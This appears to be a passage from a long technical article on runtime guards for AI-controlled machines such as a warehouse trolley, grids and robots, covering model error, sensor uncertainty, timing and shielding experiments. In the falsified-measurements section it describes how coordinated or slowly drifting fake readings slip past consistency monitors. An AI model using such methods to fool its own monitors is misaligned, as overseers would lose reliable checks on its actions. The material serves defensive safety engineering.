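| 2.0 m/s² | 1.31 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.68 m |
| 1.4 m/s² | 1.78 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 2.41 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.62 m |

Allowing for braking of 1.4 m/s² makes the trolley safe on this wet floor, with 10 cm to spare. But the guard then requires 36 per cent more clear floor, even on dry days when the trolley doesn't need it. The warehouse could keep the old distance by running the trolley at just under 1.7 m/s. Neither measure is enough if spilled oil cuts the braking to 1.0 m/s².

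### Ranges, with and without odds

The most basic remedy for model error is to replace a single value with a range, as with the five-state machine. If the warehouse floor has been wet on 5 per cent of days, and nothing about the building or the weather is changing, engineers can also use 5 per cent as a probability. They may have no such figure for the chance that a person will step towards the trolley.

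Suppose the floor is wet in 5 per cent of encounters. The trolley always stops in time on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it hits anyone who walks towards it, though not someone who stands still. A designer who guesses that people walk towards it 1 per cent of the time gets a collision risk of 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 per cent per encounter. That figure becomes too low if the agent starts delivering parcels and staff walk up to collect them. If the model assigns no probabilities to what people do, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, the upper limit on the risk is 5 per cent. This is a hundred times higher, but it holds whatever the staff do.

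When several quantities have wide ranges, their effects compound quickly. If a wet floor, worn brakes and a heavy load can each cut the braking deceleration by 20 per cent, all three together cut it from 2 m/s² to about 1.0 m/s², and the required distance rises to about 2.4 m. Engineers can often rule out some combinations. For example, a daily brake test would let them exclude worn brakes, as long as the test is carried out.

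### Testing the model against the machine

Engineers use conformance testing to find out whether a range is wide enough. They give the model and the machine the same commands, compute the range of behaviour the model allows, and check whether the measured behaviour falls inside it. If the trolley's braking lies between 1.4 and 2 m/s², it should stop from 2 m/s within 1.00 to 1.43 m. A measured stop of 1.2 m conforms, but one of 1.5 m shows that the model is wrong, and the engineers must then either widen the braking range or look for a missing cause.

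Good test results can't prove that a model includes everything that matters, so the choice of tests is important. *Physical AI* gives several rules for testing. Data that engineers used to fit a model can't show that the fit is accurate. Tests at new speeds, loads and points of contact help distinguish a wrong parameter value, which further fitting can correct, from a physical mechanism missing from the model. Engineers should also report errors separately for free movement, first contact, sustained contact and release. Most of a recording is easy, steady movement, so a low average error can hide serious errors at the moment of impact.

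The tests must also cover what the agent will do. A simulator fitted to one agent's behaviour can be wrong in situations that agent never entered. When engineers install a new agent, they need new tests of the simulator, preferably including the plans the new agent ranks highest.

### How many trials a small risk needs

Engineers could skip the model and count collisions over many runs of the trolley, much like the test miles of an autonomous car. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent when p is 10⁻⁴:

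n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 30,000

At five minutes per trial, including resets, 30,000 trials take 2,500 hours, or more than three months of testing around the clock. If one trial fails, about 47,000 are needed to support the same claim. Studies of real robots typically run tens or hundreds of trials, according to *Physical AI*, and a hundred trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3 per cent.

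The trials must also be independent, and a thousand consecutive stops on the same dry floor are close to one trial repeated. A simulator may complete 30,000 runs in minutes, but those runs estimate the failure rate of the simulated trolley, not the real one. *Physical AI* describes SureSim, a method that combines real and simulated trials, using paired trials to estimate and correct the simulator's bias. This reduces the number of hardware trials by 20 to 25 per cent. Even if that saving held for very rare failures, more than 22,000 real trials would still be needed.

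Engineers get more information from their trials by testing the parts of a model. They can learn almost nothing about a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ from fifty measured stops on wet and dry floors, but they can narrow the range of likely braking performance, and the guard can use that range to calculate the failure rate. The safety claim then depends on the engineers having thought of everything else that affects stopping.

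### Error bands from past predictions

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a range for its next one, without any theory of why the errors occur. Suppose engineers record 99 predictions of where the trolley will stop and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 12 cm, the next error will be at most 12 cm with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This holds if the new case is just like the old ones, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places are within the range.

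The technical term for "just like the old ones" is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would make no statistical difference. An agent can easily break this condition. Suppose the errors are under 2 cm when the trolley drives gently and over 2 cm when it drives hard, and 90 per cent of the recorded drives were gentle. The 90 per cent band is then 2 cm. If a new agent drives hard half the time, the band covers only half of its errors, even though the trolley and the model haven't changed.

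Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect using 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding things. A fixed world model predicted features of the next camera image. They set the band using mostly small movements and tested it on mostly large ones. In the most extreme case, a band meant to cover 90 per cent of errors covered 55 per cent.

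One correction gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new agent's choices. A movement that the new agent makes 20 times as often counts 20 times as much. With this correction, coverage rose to 91 per cent, and it was almost the same when a simple classifier estimated the weights. However, the 500 weighted calibration cases carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones.

The correction is valid only if the old data include every kind of movement the new agent makes and each movement still has the same physical consequences, so a newly wet floor invalidates the band. The 90 per cent is an average over all cases, and coverage could be much lower when the arm touches something. Mittal and Gupta predicted one step at a time, and their errors are in image features, which are not directly comparable with a gap in metres.

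The method also needs a lot of data when the allowed failure rate is low. To get a finite band that fails at most once in 10,000 cases, engineers need at least 9,999 calibration cases, because with fewer, the rank the method requires is higher than the number of cases.

### Detecting that reality has left the model

A model may pass every test before deployment and become wrong later. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed at Carnegie Mellon University, addresses this by deriving runtime monitors from a model that engineers have proved safe. After each step, one monitor checks whether the measured change is one the model allows. Another checks whether the proof covers the controller's chosen command. A third checks whether the system would still be safe after the next step under the worst of the stated disturbances.

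In the trolley model, full braking might always slow the trolley by 1.4 to 2 m/s². Its speed must then fall by 0.14 to 0.20 m/s during a tenth of a second of full braking. If it falls by only 0.10 m/s, the brakes are weaker than any the proof covered, and the guarantee no longer applies. As long as the measurements stay consistent with the model, the real trolley's path is one the proof covered.

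ModelPlex derives its monitors logically from the model, so nobody has to guess which quantities to watch or where to set the thresholds. But as in the earlier oil spill example, the first sign of weak brakes may come too late to help. Monitors are better at catching gradual changes. If full braking falls from 2.0 to 1.8 and then 1.6 m/s² over several months, the trolley can go in for repair before its braking falls to 1.4 m/s².

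### Models learned from video

All these methods are easiest to apply to a model whose quantities engineers can interpret. Many robotics researchers now train neural networks to predict what a camera will see after an action. These models can represent cloth, liquids and clutter that nobody knows how to describe in equations. But their errors are harder to locate, because they are spread across the network's weights rather than confined to one wrong number or missing part.

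Those errors can be very large even for simple physics. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave leading video generators an image of a ball in mid-air and measured how fast it fell. Each model's average acceleration was between 0.38 and 2.27 m/s², compared with 9.81 m/s² for gravity on Earth. A cup falling from a one-metre table lands after 0.45 seconds, but at those rates it would take between 0.9 and 2.3 seconds. A gatekeeper that relied on such a model might approve a catch that a real robot has no time to make.

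Slow motion explained only part of the error in the videos. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues rescaled time to correct for it, the average improved, but results still varied widely from scene to scene. They also generated videos of two balls dropped together from different heights. The balls should fall the same distance in the same time whatever the speed of the video, but in most models they didn't. Extra training on 100 clips raised one model's average acceleration from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², though individual results still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64. These were general-purpose video generators from 2025, and models built for robots may do better.

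Robot models have a different bias, which comes from their training data. *WALL-SS* (2026), which describes a world model for robots, explains that operators mostly record successful demonstrations. If nearly every closing gripper in the data lifts an object, the model can learn that closing the gripper is enough to lift one. It may then show the object jumping across a visible gap into the gripper. The training data therefore also includes recordings of failures and recoveries. This bias is particularly dangerous for a gatekeeper because it makes bad plans look successful.

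Predictions also get worse the further ahead they run. *LaWM* (2026) explains that a predicted video can look reasonable briefly while its errors compound and its energy drifts. In 30-second tests for *Cycle-World* (2026), the baseline model's objects soon left their proper paths and the background deteriorated. The improved model largely prevented this, but the comparison was made by eye, so it doesn't measure how far objects were from their correct positions. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports 15 to 24 per cent lower image errors over long predictions and in unfamiliar conditions, but still describes both as weaknesses of the field.

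Minecraft is the easiest place to measure such errors, because researchers can compare a learned model with the real game as often as they like. Decart and Etched released Oasis, a playable model of Minecraft, in 2024. Its landscape often changed when a player looked away and back. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) had a much better model, and an agent that had practised only inside it occasionally found diamonds in the real game. Many failed attempts at finding diamonds are acceptable, so a model can be good enough for training and still be too inaccurate for a gatekeeper.

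Some learned models now estimate their own uncertainty. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes a video model that predicted how a robot would pick up a pot. The model wrongly added a green object to the gripper, but marked that part of the image as highly uncertain. Its uncertainty estimates were well calibrated on held-out recordings, but those recordings came from the same dataset as the training data.

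*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) comes closer to what a gatekeeper needs. Its method puts a set of possible next states around the model's prediction and uses conformal prediction to make the set large enough to contain the actual next state with a chosen probability. A planner can then prepare for every state in the set. A separate threshold detects situations unlike the training data. However, the guarantee assumes exchangeability, and the states are the network's internal codes. To turn a limit on those codes into a limit on the trolley's distance from a person, somebody must also bound the error in converting the codes to distances.

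Without such a bound, a learned model's wrong but confident prediction can make an unsafe action appear certified, which *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a "predictive safety illusion". Using several copies of the model doesn't solve this, because copies trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

A learned model can still give the guard an extra reason to reject a movement. If the hand-written model approves a movement but the video model predicts a spill, the guard can reject it. A false alarm then only wastes some time, provided that stopping is safe. Letting the video model approve a movement that the hand-written model rejects would require a proven limit on the video model's errors.

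## Whether the check can see the true state and finish in time

A gatekeeper with an exact world model and a correct proof can still approve something dangerous, because both describe only what follows from a given starting state. For the five-state machine, the certificate shows that the probability of failure is at most 1/729 from state 1 and at most 1/81 from state 2. If a faulty sensor reports state 1 when the machine is in state 2, the real risk is about nine times the limit the gatekeeper relied on.

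A gatekeeper for a real machine always works from a state estimate, which contains errors and is already slightly old when the check begins.

### The trolley with an imperfect sensor

The runtime guard let the trolley speed up for a tenth of a second if the person was at least 1.31 m away. That figure assumed an exact, instantaneous measurement. Now suppose the trolley has its original brakes, but the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.10 m, and 0.15 s pass between the measurement and the moment the command takes effect. At 2 m/s the trolley covers 0.30 m during the delay, so the guard has to require:

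1.31 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 1.71 m

A guard that ignored the error and the delay would approve the acceleration at a reading of 1.6 m. But the person might be 1.5 m away at the time of the reading and 1.2 m away when the trolley starts to speed up. The trolley would then hit them at about 0.66 m/s.

The delay counts only once because the approved plan already includes the braking. If the guard had to wait for a new measurement before applying the brakes, a second delay, now at 2.1 m/s, would add another 0.32 m.

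Or gives a general form of this rule. Let U be the set of all states that the real one might be, given the errors and age of the measurements. Write each safety requirement as a function c(a, s) of the action and the state that is zero or less when the requirement holds. The guard then approves action a only if:

max over s in U of c(a, s) ≤ 0

For the trolley, c is the required distance minus the gap, so the worst state in U is the one with the smallest gap. As a measurement gets older, U grows and the guard becomes more conservative, even though the safety requirement stays the same.

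The rule works only if U contains the true state. Engineers can measure a sensor's ordinary noise and set an error limit such as 0.10 m, but that limit doesn't cover cases where the sensor misses a person altogether. The sensor then measures the distance to the wall behind them, so the reading may be wrong by several metres.

### Combining measurements

Engineers can often shrink U by combining several measurements. Suppose a substation receives power on one line and sends all of it out on two others, A and B. Its three meters, each accurate to within 1 MW, read 100 MW coming in, 61 MW on line A and 41 MW on line B. Going by its own meter alone, line A could be carrying up to 62 MW. But at most 101 MW is coming in and at least 40 MW is leaving on line B, so line A carries at most 61 MW. If line A's safe limit is 61.5 MW, the combined readings confirm that it is within the limit, while its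 own meter alone would not.

This calculation relies on the model of the wiring. If a maintenance crew has connected a second incoming line that isn't in the model, line A could be carrying 62 MW after all.

### When the agent and the guard share a mistake

Some of the state may be out of sight, such as a person behind a pallet. A cautious guard treats a hidden area as if somebody were in it. If the hidden area begins 1.2 m ahead, the trolley must slow to about 1.8 m/s to be sure of stopping for a person standing there. If that person might walk towards the trolley at 1.5 m/s, the trolley must slow to just under 0.8 m/s.

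The guard can be this cautious only if its data show that the area is hidden. The warehouse robot, for example, needs 0.95 m of clear floor. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m that the robot can rely on, the guard should stop it. But suppose the robot's map is out of date and shows open floor, and the agent proposes a shortcut. A content filter passes the instruction because "move to the target pallet" is harmless. The motor controller may also accept the speed command because it uses the same map. No component reports an error, and the robot drives into space that may not be clear.

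In Or's terms, a silent failure occurs when the guard approves an action that it would have refused had it known the true state, or when its evidence about the state was too weak to support approval. An approval based on a frozen camera image is therefore a silent failure even if the floor happens to be clear.

### Why existing guardrails do not transfer directly

Or's review covers eleven areas of research, from robot models and simulators to control theory and content filters, and asks what each assumes about the others. Barrier functions and runtime assurance, the methods behind most small guards, both assume that the state is valid. Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs can warn that it may not be, but they don't decide whether a particular action is still acceptable. Or gives four reasons why existing guardrails can't simply move to AI-controlled machines:

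- An instruction can be harmless and still lead to a dangerous or impossible movement, so checking language isn't enough.
- Safety filters for controllers expect known dynamics, explicit state variables and a defined safe set, whereas an AI model may produce a route, a piece of code or an internal code for a movement.
- Runtime assurance expects a monitor to judge the controller against trusted conditions, but the monitor now also has to judge whether the state estimate is good enough to support any decision.
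- Each site has its own restricted areas, load limits, working practices and record-keeping duties, which a general-purpose model's refusal rules don't cover.

The second reason depends partly on where engineers put the guard. Whatever form a plan takes, the robot eventually sends speed or force commands to its motors, and a guard can check those, although it has less time by then. The third reason is harder to avoid, because moving the guard closer to the motors doesn't give it better information about the person.

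Or's answer is to require several separate approvals for each action, covering the instruction, the state estimate, physical feasibility, timing, site rules, the fallback and the record of the decision. If any one of these checks fails, the action is not approved. The review includes no test of such a system. The argument would be weaker, Or says, if tests on varied machines showed that a model's own confidence, a low-level filter or a content filter consistently prevented silent failures by itself.

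### What independent sensors buy

A guard with its own sensors can catch a mistake made by the agent's sensors, but one cause, such as the fog in the earlier example, can degrade both sets at once. Suppose each set misses a person once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses were independent, both sets would miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if dust in the air blinds both sets in one encounter in 10,000, they miss the same person about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. Improving either set's performance in clear air would hardly change that figure. A sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as a pressure-sensitive floor mat, would help much more because dust doesn't affect it.

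The guard also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. For a trolley that can safely stop, it should use the smaller reported gap. This causes more unnecessary stops, so if each sensor falsely reports an obstacle in 1 per cent of encounters, the trolley stops needlessly in about 2 per cent.

Separate software that interprets the same camera images is a weaker safeguard, because it may correct a misclassification but can't detect a person the camera never captured.

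### Falsified measurements

Sensor errors can come from attackers as well as from noise and dust, and an attacker can choose when to cause them. In their security survey, Liu and colleagues describe how a falsified signal from a camera, laser scanner or navigation system becomes part of the world state a robot uses to predict the effects of its actions.

Consistency checks catch crude attacks but can miss coordinated ones. In the substation, if an attacker lowers only line A's reading by 10 MW, the incoming and outgoing flows no longer match. But if the attacker also lowers the incoming reading by 10 MW, the three readings are as consistent as before. Line A then appears to carry 51 MW, so a guard might approve another 10 MW on a line that is almost full.

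A slow attack can get past a monitor that compares predictions with measurements. Suppose the trolley's monitor tolerates a mismatch of 2 cm in each 0.1-second step. An attacker who adds 1 cm to the reported gap at every step never triggers it, but after four seconds the gap is wrong by 40 cm. Independent sensors force the attacker to falsify several signals consistently, but they add little protection if all the signals travel over one network that the attacker controls.

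### How long a check can take

Even a check that starts from a good state estimate has to finish before the estimate is out of date. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes three timescales in factories. Interlocks, simple rules that block dangerous commands, work in under 50 milliseconds. Planning takes minutes. Between these, software decides over milliseconds to seconds whether to release commands such as restarting a conveyor. The controllers in the paper's experiments repeat a cycle called a scan every 10 milliseconds.

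For a moving machine, checking time turns into distance:

| Time the check takes | Trolley at 2 m/s | Car at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 ms, a typical search by the gatekeeper algorithm | 0.7 cm | 10 cm |
| 50 ms, the upper limit for an interlock | 10 cm | 1.5 m |
| 1 s, roughly one decision by a language model | 2 m | 30 m |

A single inequality, such as the trolley's stopping rule, fits easily into any of these cycles. In one experiment by D'Agati and colleagues, a simulated controller completed an average scan, including a comparison of this kind, in 1.6 to 5.4 millionths of a second. A search over a few backup manoeuvres can also fit, as the 3.4-millisecond result shows. With a precomputed certificate, the hard work is done before deployment, so the guard only has to calculate V for the current state and compare it with a threshold. If the state is uncertain, the guard has to use the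 highest V across the set of possible states. A full proof search may take hours or never finish, so for robots and vehicles it has to happen before deployment.

A grid operator needs checks at more than one speed. After a power station fails, protective equipment has to act at once, following a rule that engineers worked out in advance. When the operator is deciding which stations to run later in the day, there is time to simulate many possible failures.

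An order in a supply chain can often wait for hours, which might be enough time for a proof, but the situation may change before the proof is finished. D'Agati and colleagues measured how often decisions went out of date, using the event log of a workshop that makes parts to order. Within a minute, fewer than 1 per cent were out of date, or 14 per cent if the scheduler made them at the moment a machine became free. Within an hour, 5 to 43 per cent were out of date, depending on how the plant scheduled its work. An hour-long proof would therefore often have needed repeating at this plant, though the percentages may not apply to others.

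### When time runs out

If the guard hasn't answered by its deadline, the machine must treat the missing answer as a refusal, and something other than the guard must enforce this. Suppose the trolley is travelling at 2 m/s and the person is at least 1.4 m away. Braking takes 1.0 m, so the trolley can travel another 0.4 m, which takes 0.2 s, before it must brake. A guard that takes 0.3 s is too late even if its answer is right. Either a separate timer must apply the brakes at 0.2 s, or the trolley must already be following an approved plan that ends in braking.

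Or therefore proposes counting how often a guard intervenes in time, as well as how often it intervenes at all. If a guard intervenes on 95 of 100 unsafe actions but 20 of those interventions come too late to stop the action, its rate of timely intervention is 75 per cent.

A deadline can also be too strict. When D'Agati and colleagues made the network delay longer than a command's validity period, their software also rejected otherwise valid commands. If a process cannot be stopped safely, even refusing a command can do harm, so engineers have to prepare the fallback before the deadline.

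### Between approval and execution

An approval that was correct when the guard gave it can become wrong before the command runs. D'Agati and colleagues give the example of an assembly station whose conveyor has stopped. A planner built on a language model issues a restart command, which waits for an operator's confirmation. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. If the restart command still goes through, the conveyor may start while someone is working on it.

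In this design, every command lists the conditions it depends on. The restart command states when the planner made the decision, how long it stays valid, and that the line must be in run mode with the gripper open. A program called XAIR checks these conditions when the command arrives and again just before releasing it. XAIR can only check the conditions it is given. When the planner left out the run-mode condition, XAIR released the restart after every pause. Plant operators can prevent this by adding conditions that the planner can't remove.

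XAIR reads a copy of the line's state that lags behind the original in the controller, so the line can pause between the last check and the action. D'Agati and colleagues therefore moved that check into the controller, where it runs in the same scan as the action. They tried an interlock, which checks whether the line is in run mode at that moment. They also tried a version-conditional command, which uses a counter that rises with every change to check whether the line's state has changed since XAIR read it.

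| Last check | Started a paused line | Ignored a pause that had already ended |
|---|---|---|
| XAIR's copy only | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version comparison in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The last column matters because an operator may have opened a guard door and closed it again while the command was waiting. Everything looks normal at the final check, but the plant's rules may still require a new decision.

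D'Agati and colleagues warn against reading too much into these totals. The zeros in the controller tests follow from the design, and the 567 depends on when they chose to pause the line. They consider the length of the unprotected interval more informative. With the components in separate containers on one server, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Over a local wireless network, the range was 20 to 40 milliseconds. Over a long-distance connection, it was 160 to at least 200 milliseconds, the longest delay they tried.

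Version checks can also reject valid commands. If updates raise the version counter at random times, at an average rate λ, and the two checks are Δ apart, the chance of rejecting a valid command is 1 − e^(−λΔ). With 100 updates a second and 10 milliseconds between checks, that chance is 63 per cent. In their main test, checks on a counter that rose with every change in the plant rejected 12 per cent of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64 per cent at 100.

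When XAIR counted only changes to the values a command depends on, these losses disappeared for slow signals such as the line's mode. But when a pressure reading changed constantly without crossing its limit, XAIR still rejected 37 per cent of valid commands. Counting a change only when a condition became true or false solved this too, but XAIR then had to re-evaluate the affected conditions at every update. With 10,000 registered conditions, even the faster of two designs handled only about 11 updates a second.

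Stop commands skip these checks, because a missing condition or a lost connection shouldn't delay a stop. A stop also cancels earlier commands to the same machine. Without that rule, XAIR released 238 of 330 waiting restarts after a stop, and with the rule it released none.

All of these tests used software controllers, with no physical inputs or outputs. D'Agati and colleagues say XAIR doesn't provide physical safety, and they leave force limits, collision protection and emergency stops to separate equipment. XAIR also doesn't verify who sends commands or plant-state updates, so it offers little protection against falsified data.

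Their solution works because only the controller can change the line's state. A person can move independently of the controller, and even a check in the same scan as the motor command relies on a measurement from slightly earlier. Some unprotected interval therefore always remains, and the trolley's guard needs the additional 0.30 m to cover it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, apply similar reasoning to high-risk AI actions in general. In their design, an approval covers one exact action, works only once, and is checked again when used. They tested the design on financial transfers and say it can't establish that the evidence behind an approval is true.

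### Checks in recent software for robot agents

Developers of robot agents have started to build some of these ideas into their software. The system by Wang and colleagues measures the clearance in four directions before the language model chooses a movement, and again before the robot's base moves. The language model can't skip this check, and the software blocks the movement if no direction is clear and shortens a straight movement that would go too far.

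After each attempt to handle an object, a separate evaluator compares the camera images with a description of the intended result. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't sway its verdict, but the agent and evaluator both rely on the robot's cameras. In a test on 90 moments from real robot tasks, the evaluator was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Its only errors were reporting success for 6.7 per cent of failed attempts and 13.3 per cent of unfinished ones. These errors can affect later decisions because the software updates its record of the scene after a reported success. If the evaluator wrongly confirms that the robot has picked up a cup, the agent chooses its next action as if the cup were in the gripper. Wang and colleagues describe their safety measures as a first attempt and leave open questions about force limits, safety around people, and use outside the laboratory.

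*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the security survey) uses five layers of protection. Before a task starts, the software checks that the robot has the sensors and functions the task needs. It then converts each command into the robot's own units and coordinates, and checks it against limits on position, speed and acceleration. While the robot works, each component sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and the software ends the task if one goes missing so the robot doesn't continue on old information. The last layer is the robot's own collision detection, force limits and emergency stop.

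A heartbeat signal shows that a component is running, but a camera with a dirty lens can still send one on time. The command checks mainly compare a movement with the robot's limits, so a command based on a wrong estimate of a person's position could pass them all. Liu, Chen and colleagues leave the final decision to the robot's built-in safeguards, so the person's safety would then depend on what those safeguards can detect.

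## What tests in simulators and on hardware have shown

In simulators, guards have often cut an agent's safety violations to zero or nearly zero. But many of these guards had advantages that a real guard lacks, so the results mean little unless we know what information each guard had. There have been fewer tests on real machines, and the results have been worse. For example, the drone with a barrier-function filter failed to maintain safety in 4 of its 16 outdoor flights.

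### Guards that can run the game ahead

A guard has the greatest advantage when it can use the game itself as its world model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety rules for 31 Atari games and tested six agents trained with the leading methods of the time. All six broke 24 of the rules. The only rules all six kept were four that an agent pressing buttons at random would keep more than half the time. Some agents kept rules that look hard to people, such as never dying, but agents broke many rules that need no foresight, such as staying within bounds.

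The guard built by Giacobbe and colleagues starts from the current state of the game, tries every combination of moves for a limited number of steps, and blocks any move that could lead to a violation within those steps. With the guard, every agent kept all the rules that need no foresight, and some agents also kept harder rules that they had previously broken. The researchers say the guard didn't interfere with the agents' main objective.

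The guard's predictions came from the emulator, the program that runs the game, so they were always right. But they extended only a short way ahead, so the guard could allow a move that made a later violation unavoidable.

Other simulated tests show that a good score is weak evidence of safety. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. The unguarded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. Agents with a guard broke it only a few times and earned high rewards early on.

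An agent that passes a safety test may still fail when conditions change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) reports tests of a learned controller for a cart that has to move while balancing a pole. The controller stayed safe in all 100 test runs without a guard, and adding one only reduced its reward. When the researchers made the runs longer, the unguarded controller's chance of staying safe fell almost to zero, while the guarded one stayed safe every time.

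A test can also give a guard nothing to prevent, in which case a low violation rate reflects the map more than the guard. In one set of grid worlds in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), guarded and unguarded agents had nearly the same rewards and the same number of violations, possibly because the pits were too far from the best routes to matter.

### Safe but useless

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports the opposite problem in a test on MuJoCo's one-legged hopping robot. Its guard combined a learned model of the robot with a backup controller that holds the robot near its balanced position. The robot stayed safe for all 1,000 steps, but the guard intervened at every step, so the agent never controlled the robot. The paper concludes that practical performance depends on the backup controller and on how large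 a region of safe states can be verified.

A better recovery method can reduce how often a guard has to step in. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two guards on simulated robots. Both rarely stepped in when obstacles were stationary. With moving obstacles, the older guard stepped in 124.1 times per run on average, often because obstacles repeatedly blocked the robot. The newer guard, which takes the task into account when planning each recovery, stepped in 24.7 times. Both guards kept the robots safe, so counting only safety violations would not have shown this difference.

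### Guards that have to learn the rules

A physical system comes without an emulator, so the more relevant simulator tests are those in which the guard has to learn how its surroundings behave. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) tried this on six toy tasks, with 30 trials of each. The table gives the average number of training episodes in which the agent did something unsafe:

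| Task | Without a guard | With a learned guard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,723 | 38 | more than 99% |
| Water tank | 1,884 | 177 | 91% |
| Cliff walk | 1,493 | 478 | 68% |
| Pavement walk | 374 | 273 | 27% |
| Grid world | 6,996 | 5,623 | 20% |
| Self-driving car | 6,403 | 5,662 | 12% |

The guard almost eliminated unsafe episodes in the taxi task but made little difference to the simulated car. In the pavement task, results varied more between trials than between the guarded and unguarded agents.

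Two studies built guards that use learned world models to predict what will happen in a simulated scene. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), the guard predicted two to six steps ahead and cut violations in testing about sevenfold. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) reports smaller gains. In the game Assault, violations during training fell by 27 per cent, from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, violations fell by 69 per cent, but the best score also fell by 38 per cent, from 11,400 to 7,040. The researchers didn't repeat these runs with different random seeds, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A higher score with a guard is still plausible because, as Könighofer and colleagues note, enforcing safety can improve performance when the safe behaviour is also good for the task.

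In all these tests with learned models, some violations remained. These results are a better guide to how guards will perform in physical systems than the perfect results of guards with access to the true rules.

Minecraft would be a good place to extend such tests because its world is much richer and researchers can still read its state exactly. The Minecraft agents described earlier were tested on skill. Voyager had to explore and learn to make things, and Dreamer 4 had to find diamonds. Neither had a gatekeeper between the agent and the game, so their successes are evidence about planning and world models rather than safety.

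### A learned guard for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery*, a 2026 conference paper by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, presents ReGuard, a guard for agents that run on language models. Many guards for such agents classify a proposed output as safe or unsafe and refuse the unsafe ones, but ReGuard also learns what to do instead.

It starts from a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative after a failure. The value of an action is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent takes the action and then does its best to stay safe:

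value of action = min(margin just after the action, value of the best next action)

If the trolley is moving at 2 m/s and is 1.4 m from a person, full braking stops it 0.4 m away from them, so braking has a value of 0.4. At the same speed but only 0.9 m away, even full braking has a value of −0.1. The trolley can no longer avoid a collision, although the current margin is still 0.9 m.

ReGuard learns these values by trial and error in a simulator, using a slightly modified version of the equation to stabilize training. The values provide both a monitor and a fallback policy. ReGuard allows the agent's action if its value is positive and otherwise substitutes an action with a high value. The guard is a small language model, with about a billion parameters, that reads a text description of the situation.

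In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed and the controller steers it left, right or straight on. When ReGuard's fallback policy did all the steering, the car reached its goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A version with direct access to the car's true position failed in 13.2 per cent. GPT-5, with its reasoning at the minimal setting and no special training, failed in 59.4 per cent. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models might do better.

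ReGuard was wrong most often about actions after which its own fallback policy failed. It correctly called only 56 per cent of these actions unsafe and approved the other 44 per cent because it overestimated the policy's ability to recover.

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guard trained only to predict whether the next step would be a failure. That guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, whereas a real car would still be moving. Giving it a good fallback policy hardly improved the number of safe arrivals, because its alarms came too late for any fallback to work. ReGuard did better with all three driving agents they tried, without being retrained for each one.

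The shopping test used eight online carts, each over a $50 budget. The agent could remove only five items before checkout, so it had to choose expensive ones. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven carts, while a standard Llama model with eight billion parameters succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems with any confidence.

In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. With advice, the driver's failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. The rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent for a driver that responded only to urgent warnings. ReGuard was given the correct steering action as part of its input, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out the correct action itself.

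None of this is a proof, because ReGuard's values are estimates from sampled runs, with no bound on their error in situations outside those runs. Current tools are far from able to check the equation everywhere. The driving description enters the network as about 380,000 numbers, whereas the box-by-box method for certificates handled five state variables. Even a complete check would apply only to the simulator, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many applications lack a simulator with reliable safety outcomes. A designer could still use ReGuard as the backup controller in black-box Simplex, where a separate module checks each recovery plan before the machine relies on it.

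### A drone, a pendulum and a rover

Zhong, Cao and colleagues tested a guard in simulation and on a real drone in *Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (2022). The drone had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle in both the north–south and east–west directions for one minute. Before the flight, a program divided the possible positions and speeds in each direction into about 2,000 cells and worked out the safest response for each cell, assuming the vehicle might try to get away. Ten times a second, the guard estimated the chance that the drone would go outside the half-metre limit before the minute ended. It accepted the main controller's command only if that chance was at most 1 per cent.

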